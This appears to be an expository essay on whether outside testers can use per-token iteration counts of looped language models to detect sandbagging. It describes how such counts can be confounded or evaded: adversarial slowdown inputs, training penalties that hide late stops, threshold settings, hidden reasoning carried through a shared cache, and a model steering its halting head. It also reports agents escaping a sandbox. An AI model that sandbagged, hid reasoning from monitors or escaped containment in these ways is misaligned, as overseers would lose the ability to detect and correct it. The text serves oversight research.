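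A long prompt acts as a batch because the model processes all its tokens together. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a pass over 2,048 tokens ran at least 3.98 of Ouro-2.6B's four iterations at every threshold. The time the model takes to process a prompt is therefore almost no evidence of how long any one token needed.

An average iteration count calculated from generation speed can also be too high. With 32 sequences in a batch, Wu and colleagues' 370-million-parameter model generated text about 1.6 times as fast with variable depth as it did at its full eight iterations. It would have run about 2.3 times as fast at a fixed depth equal to its average iteration count per token.

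Even without batching, differences in reply length would hide the effect on response time. An extra 0.1 iterations per token adds 20 iterations to a 200-token reply. At four iterations per token, a final sentence five tokens longer would add the same amount of time. Any delay from the network or a busy server would come on top of that.

### What outside testers would need from a developer

A developer that keeps its weights private would have to give testers a fixed version of the model, a batch not shared with other users, and the ability to set the cap and threshold, turn off early stopping, and reuse the same random starting state. Otherwise, testers couldn't rule out that a change in the counts came from a change in the service.

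They would also need the record for each token. For a model with four iterations, it could be as short as 12 numbers: a halting probability, a leading candidate and that candidate's margin after each iteration. If the model has no halting head and always runs the same number of iterations, only the other eight numbers are available. A single average per reply would be much less useful because it would hide the token positions where a decision might show.

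To interpret these numbers, testers would need to know the iteration counts the developer trained with, the halting head's loss and prior, and whether any reward depended on the counts. They would also need permission to fine-tune the model, or a developer willing to do it for them, because model organisms made from Ouro can't show how sensitive the method is on a much larger model.

Some of this information could appear in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks. It is unclear whether any card reports iteration data. Azizi and colleagues state that safety evaluations give one number per model, measured at full depth, but this is a general remark, not based on a survey of system cards. A useful entry would list the cap, the exit rule and its threshold, the average number of steps taken on named test sets, and the share of tokens that reached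 the cap, with separate figures for prompts and replies.

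## How the count can be manipulated or bypassed

Even complete records from a developer are poor evidence if something other than the task has altered the model's stopping point. A user can alter it through the prompt, a developer through training, and an operator through the settings. The model might also do hidden work without raising any token's count, or learn to control when it stops.

### Inputs that delay stopping

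Research on this problem began with multi-exit networks, which are ordinary networks with small classifiers attached at several depths. They stop once the classifiers' predictions are confident or consistent enough. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, altered images too slightly for a person to notice and reduced the networks' early-exit efficacy, a measure of how early they stop, by 90% to 100%. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency*, altered at most a tenth of the words in each text input and removed about 80% of the efficiency gain from early exits.

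Attacks that aim only to cause wrong answers often don't delay stopping. In one of Hong and colleagues' tests, such an attack cut an image network's accuracy from 89% to 10%, yet the network stopped earlier, and its efficacy (a measure of early stopping) rose from 0.77 to 0.85. A low iteration count is therefore not evidence that the answer is correct.

In *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown*, Coalson, Ritter and colleagues (2023) examined which input changes delay a text model. In one sentence, replacing "He" with "Her" made the model skip all 11 early exits. Most of the successful changes broke subject-verb agreement or altered a name. People also make such changes by accident, so a typo or a different surname in one of two matched prompts might raise the count without any deliberation by the model.

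Having a chatbot clean up the text first protected the models, but training them on attacked examples did not. A tester who uses the clean-up should apply it to both prompts in a pair and then check that the cue about testing is still there.

Three arXiv searches found no attack of this kind on a recurrent-depth model. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, cites work from 2025 on multi-exit networks and on prompts that make language models write very long replies. A longer reply raises the total number of iterations but doesn't necessarily raise the count for any single token.

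The nearest test on looped models is the noise experiment by Olszowiec and colleagues. No token could stop early, so the experiment measured changes in the answers but not in the iteration counts. With noise twice the size of the state, the smaller base Ouro model refused 25% of safety requests instead of 73%. Of the 73 answers that changed, only 12 followed the harmful request, while 24 answered a harmless misreading of it and 25 began a line of reasoning that never reached an answer. If the count also changed in such a run, it might be because the model was working on a different question.

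Loops that re-read the prompt at every iteration withstood far more noise, but the prompt they re-read was always clean. If an attacker alters the prompt, the loop receives the altered version at every iteration.

### Training pressure on the count

A developer can change the iteration count directly through training. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on priors, changing one training weight cut the iterations per token from nearly the full eight to a few. Training can also affect measures based on the hidden state. The same team trained its halting models with a small penalty that makes successive states settle, so a tester who measured how far those states moved would partly be measuring the effect of the penalty.

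Some changes made to stabilize training also alter the count. *Closing the Loop* (2026) identifies early collapse of the exit gate as a key source of instability in looped models. *RecurTrace* (2026) describes a model that must run at least two iterations, so that its halting head can't collapse to one. A token that might have needed only one iteration is therefore logged with two.

Tuning for another purpose can have a similar effect. Olszowiec and colleagues report that the state settled for 10% to 19% of tokens in the smaller base Ouro model and for 40% to 62% in its reasoning-trained version.

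A tester can handle these shifts by measuring a new baseline for each checkpoint. Training that rewards or penalises the signal itself is a much more serious problem. Suppose that 60% of a model's sandbagged answers stop late, compared with 20% of its honest ones. A late stop is then three times as likely under sandbagging, so it would raise a tester's estimate of the probability that an answer is sandbagged from 10% to 25%. Now suppose the developer penalises late stops on test-like prompts until both rates fall to 5%. A late stop would then leave the estimate at 10%, even if the model sandbagged as often as before.

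Penalising suspicious iteration counts during training removes evidence of sandbagging without necessarily removing the sandbagging. A model gets the same reward whether it stops sandbagging, sandbags in fewer iterations, or moves the computation to other tokens. A developer can also create this pressure without a penalty by discarding checkpoints with suspicious-looking counts.

A general penalty on computation may do less damage. If it lowered the two rates to 30% and 10%, a late stop would still be three times as likely under sandbagging as without it, though late stops would catch only half as many cases. But nobody has measured whether such a penalty lowers both rates in proportion.

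OpenAI similarly aims to keep the chain of thought away from the graders that set rewards in reinforcement learning, because it expects that enough pressure on the reasoning would make it less useful for monitoring. This rule is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses how graders saw the chain of thought in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. After investigating, OpenAI was less concerned about those particular incidents, and Redwood mostly agreed with its analysis.

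A developer can't fully apply the same rule to iterations, because a halting head needs a training signal and usually exists to save computation. Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train when a model stops. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) tests one such looped model, called RL-Halting, on binary addition.

A developer can still limit the damage by training the head only on how each iteration affects task performance, and by keeping iteration counts and any detector that uses them out of safety-related rewards. Training the head last also helps. *RecurTrace*, like Ouro's second stage, freezes the rest of the model while the head learns, so this step can't alter the hidden states or the decision iterations. Wu and colleagues found that joint training mainly improves the iterations the head already favours, so it can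 alter both. Later reinforcement learning on the whole model could change both the head and the hidden states.

Outsiders can't tell from the finished weights whether training influenced the iteration count, so they need a record of the training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. For a looped model, that documentation could state whether any reward, penalty or choice of checkpoint depended on the number of iterations.

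### Settings that flatten the signal

An operator can hide a difference between two prompts by changing the exit threshold, without changing the weights. Suppose a token's cumulative halting probabilities over four iterations are 55%, 80%, 93% and 100% after a neutral prompt, and 35%, 60%, 85% and 100% after a test-like prompt. The threshold determines whether the model runs a different number of iterations in the two cases.

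| Exit threshold | Stops after neutral prompt at | Stops after test-like prompt at |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 90% | 3 | 4 |
| 95% | 4 | 4 |

A lower cap has the same effect. With a cap of two, the 90% rule would stop both tokens at the second iteration. An operator might make either change without bad intent, choosing a strict threshold for quality or a low cap to save money.

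The halting probabilities differ in every row of the table, so a tester who has them can recover the difference that does not show up in the stopping points. If the operator fixes the iteration count, the decision iteration is still available. But no record can include what would have happened in iterations the model never ran, so if the cap is lowered, the tester has to rerun the prompts at the old cap.

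The developer may also add an exit gate after pretraining. *CHASE* (2026) describes attaching a small gate to looped models pretrained at a fixed depth and then training them further. A tester comparing two versions of a model should therefore ask whether the developer added or retrained a gate in between, because that alone could change the count.

### Work that no single token's count shows

A model can also do extra work without using more iterations on any token. Suppose recognising a test requires checking eight separate clues. The model could check one clue at each of eight tokens, within the usual number of iterations, and combine the results at a later token through attention.

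This works only for checks that don't depend on one another. In the usual design, a token at a given iteration reads what earlier tokens stored at that same iteration. A chain of reasoning in which each step needs the previous one therefore can't be longer than the cap, unless part of it passes through the written text. A monitor can read that text, but the model might choose words whose purpose the monitor would miss.

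Batching makes a token's count less reliable even as a measure of the work done at that token. Wu and colleagues explain that a stopped token in a batch keeps storing keys and values for later tokens to read. With a cap of eight iterations, a token with two realized steps could pass on the results of all eight. A tester therefore needs the number of iterations executed at each position as well as the realized steps.

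When a sequence runs alone, later tokens may read copies of the stopped token's last keys and values instead of newly computed ones. In Wu and colleagues' models, these copies differed by 13% to 26% from what the token would have computed. Running a suspicious prompt once with the copies and once with the computed values might show whether the later iterations mattered to the answer. A difference would be hard to interpret, though, because inaccurate copies can also change the answer.

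In September 2026, during the debate about Astra, a forum commenter argued that a chain of hidden reasoning could grow longer than the cap by way of the cache, the memory that holds the keys and values. Storing a separate set for every iteration takes a lot of memory, so Geiping and colleagues describe a scheme for Huginn in which several iterations share a slot and later ones overwrite earlier ones.

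Take a model with a cap of four and only two slots. Iterations one and three share the first slot, and iterations two and four share the second. The model processes token A and then token B:

- A runs four iterations. Its third overwrites what its first had stored.
- B begins its first iteration and reads the first slot, which now holds the results of A's third.
- B then completes its own four iterations.

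The longest chain of dependent steps now passes through A's first two iterations, the early part of A's third, the rest of B's first, and B's other three. The two partial iterations add up to one, so the chain is six iterations long, although neither token ran for more than four. A third token would extend it to eight. Over 100 tokens, it could reach 202, with only four iterations logged for each token. Geiping and colleagues say that attending to the later steps of earlier tokens makes the computation deeper than the number of iterations.

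If the argument is right, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* was wrong, at least for these designs, to treat written reasoning as the only way information can pass from later layers back to earlier ones. The visible tokens could be filler while the model's actual reasoning passes through the cache.

But the argument shows only that such a path exists. To use it, the model would have to learn to store an intermediate result where the next token could read it, and to keep it intact over many tokens. The path also depends on the type of cache. If each iteration has its own cache slot, the chain stays within the cap. Filling the gaps left by early stops doesn't lengthen the chain either, because a late iteration then reads an early result.

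OpenAI has not said how Astra's cache works. Pachocki said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but not whether he meant the depth for one token or for a whole reply. One commenter replied that OpenAI's statements about Astra would come close to lies if the model shared its cache in this way.

The argument came with an informal experiment in which models worked through long chains of simple operations without writing any reasoning. Astra did about three times as well as any other model tested, even after a redesign to prevent statistical shortcuts. A shared cache is only one possible explanation for the gap. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better next-token prediction in the base model and some architectural changes both improve reasoning without a chain of thought.

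A tester can ask the developer which iterations share a cache slot, and calculate the longest possible chain for the whole reply instead of for one token. If the model also works with separate slots, the tester can run the same prompts with and without sharing. If an ability disappears without sharing, and the tester can rule out a general drop in quality as the cause, that is a reason to look for hidden work in the cache.

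### Whether a model could control its own stopping

None of these routes requires a model to detect that its iterations are being counted. To control the count deliberately, the model would need a reason to change it, some information about which measure the tester uses, and a way to affect that measure. No published experiment appears to show a looped model doing this, so the evidence comes from models without loops and from signals other than iteration counts.

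The most relevant result is about activations, the numbers inside a network as it runs. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told models either to think about a concept or not to think about it. Monitors that read the activations detected the concept almost perfectly in the first case and mostly missed it in the second. When models were told to suppress the concept, one monitor detected it less than 10% of the time in 11 of 13 models. The models had not been trained against the monitors.

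The result shows that models can lower an internal signal on request. It is weaker evidence that they could conceal something they were using, because a model that obeys an instruction to ignore a concept may have little left to hide. Some models also couldn't lower the signal to the level it has when no instruction is given. The request was in the prompt, where, as the paper notes, an ordinary monitor would catch it immediately.

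Evidence on written reasoning is mixed. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which more than 13 models were told to control their chains of thought, for example by avoiding a certain word. Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, and most were below 10%. The same models followed such instructions in their final output 37.8% to 69.3% of the time. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised control over the reasoning by at most four percentage points.

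That study also found that reinforcement learning reduced this control by more than a factor of ten. But in November 2026, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase it. Developers therefore can't assume that weak control in one generation of models will persist in the next. The same caution applies to stopping, for which no one has published any measurements.

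The halting head in Wu and colleagues' models would be relatively easy for a model to control, because it computes a single weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and converts it into a probability. A model could in principle shift that sum in a way that the output layers ignore, which would change when the model stops without changing its prediction. A model seems unlikely to learn this without feedback, since an ordinary prompt contains no information about the count. Training that rewarded a low count would provide that feedback, even if the developer only wanted to save computation.

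The decision iteration is harder to fake. To make a late decision look early, the model has to make its final word the top prediction sooner, which requires finishing the hidden work sooner or doing it at another token. The model could do this, but not just by adjusting the halting gate.

Researchers could test whether a looped model can control its iteration count by telling it to settle quickly or slowly, having it process the same fixed reply under both instructions, and comparing the counts token by token. A second experiment could reward a copy of the model for hitting a target count. If the model failed when instructed but the copy succeeded when rewarded, that would suggest the danger lies mainly in training.

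### Checking the count against other signals

Because the measures respond to different pressures, a tester can learn from disagreements between them. Suppose the gate halts two iterations earlier after a round of training, but the decision iterations and the movement of the hidden state stay the same. Training most likely changed the gate and left the underlying computation mostly unchanged. A tester who had only the gate's count might conclude that the model had stopped deliberating.

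This check requires the raw hidden states, or at least the decoded predictions after every iteration. The tester should also withhold some measures from the developer, because a developer who knows the full set can train against all of them, even unintentionally. The tester can learn more from disagreement among the measures than from agreement, because they all come from the same hidden states and a single change could move them all.

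Probes can detect specific content in a model's internal state, which an iteration count does not reveal. For example, a probe might detect that a model has represented the prompt as a test, and the iteration record could then show whether the answer changed afterward. Developers already use probes in routine monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring system, followed by a reviewing model and an investigative agent.

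Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July attack on Hugging Face through this system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. The replay tested all the layers together on an incident OpenAI already knew about, so it doesn't show how much the probes contributed or how well they would detect quiet underperformance.

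Probes and the iteration count share a weakness because both depend on the hidden state, and the activation-control experiment suggests that a model able to suppress one internal signal might suppress another. A second check is most valuable when it fails for different reasons than the first. Retraining on a correct demonstration, as in the auditing game, meets this condition because it doesn't require reading hidden states.
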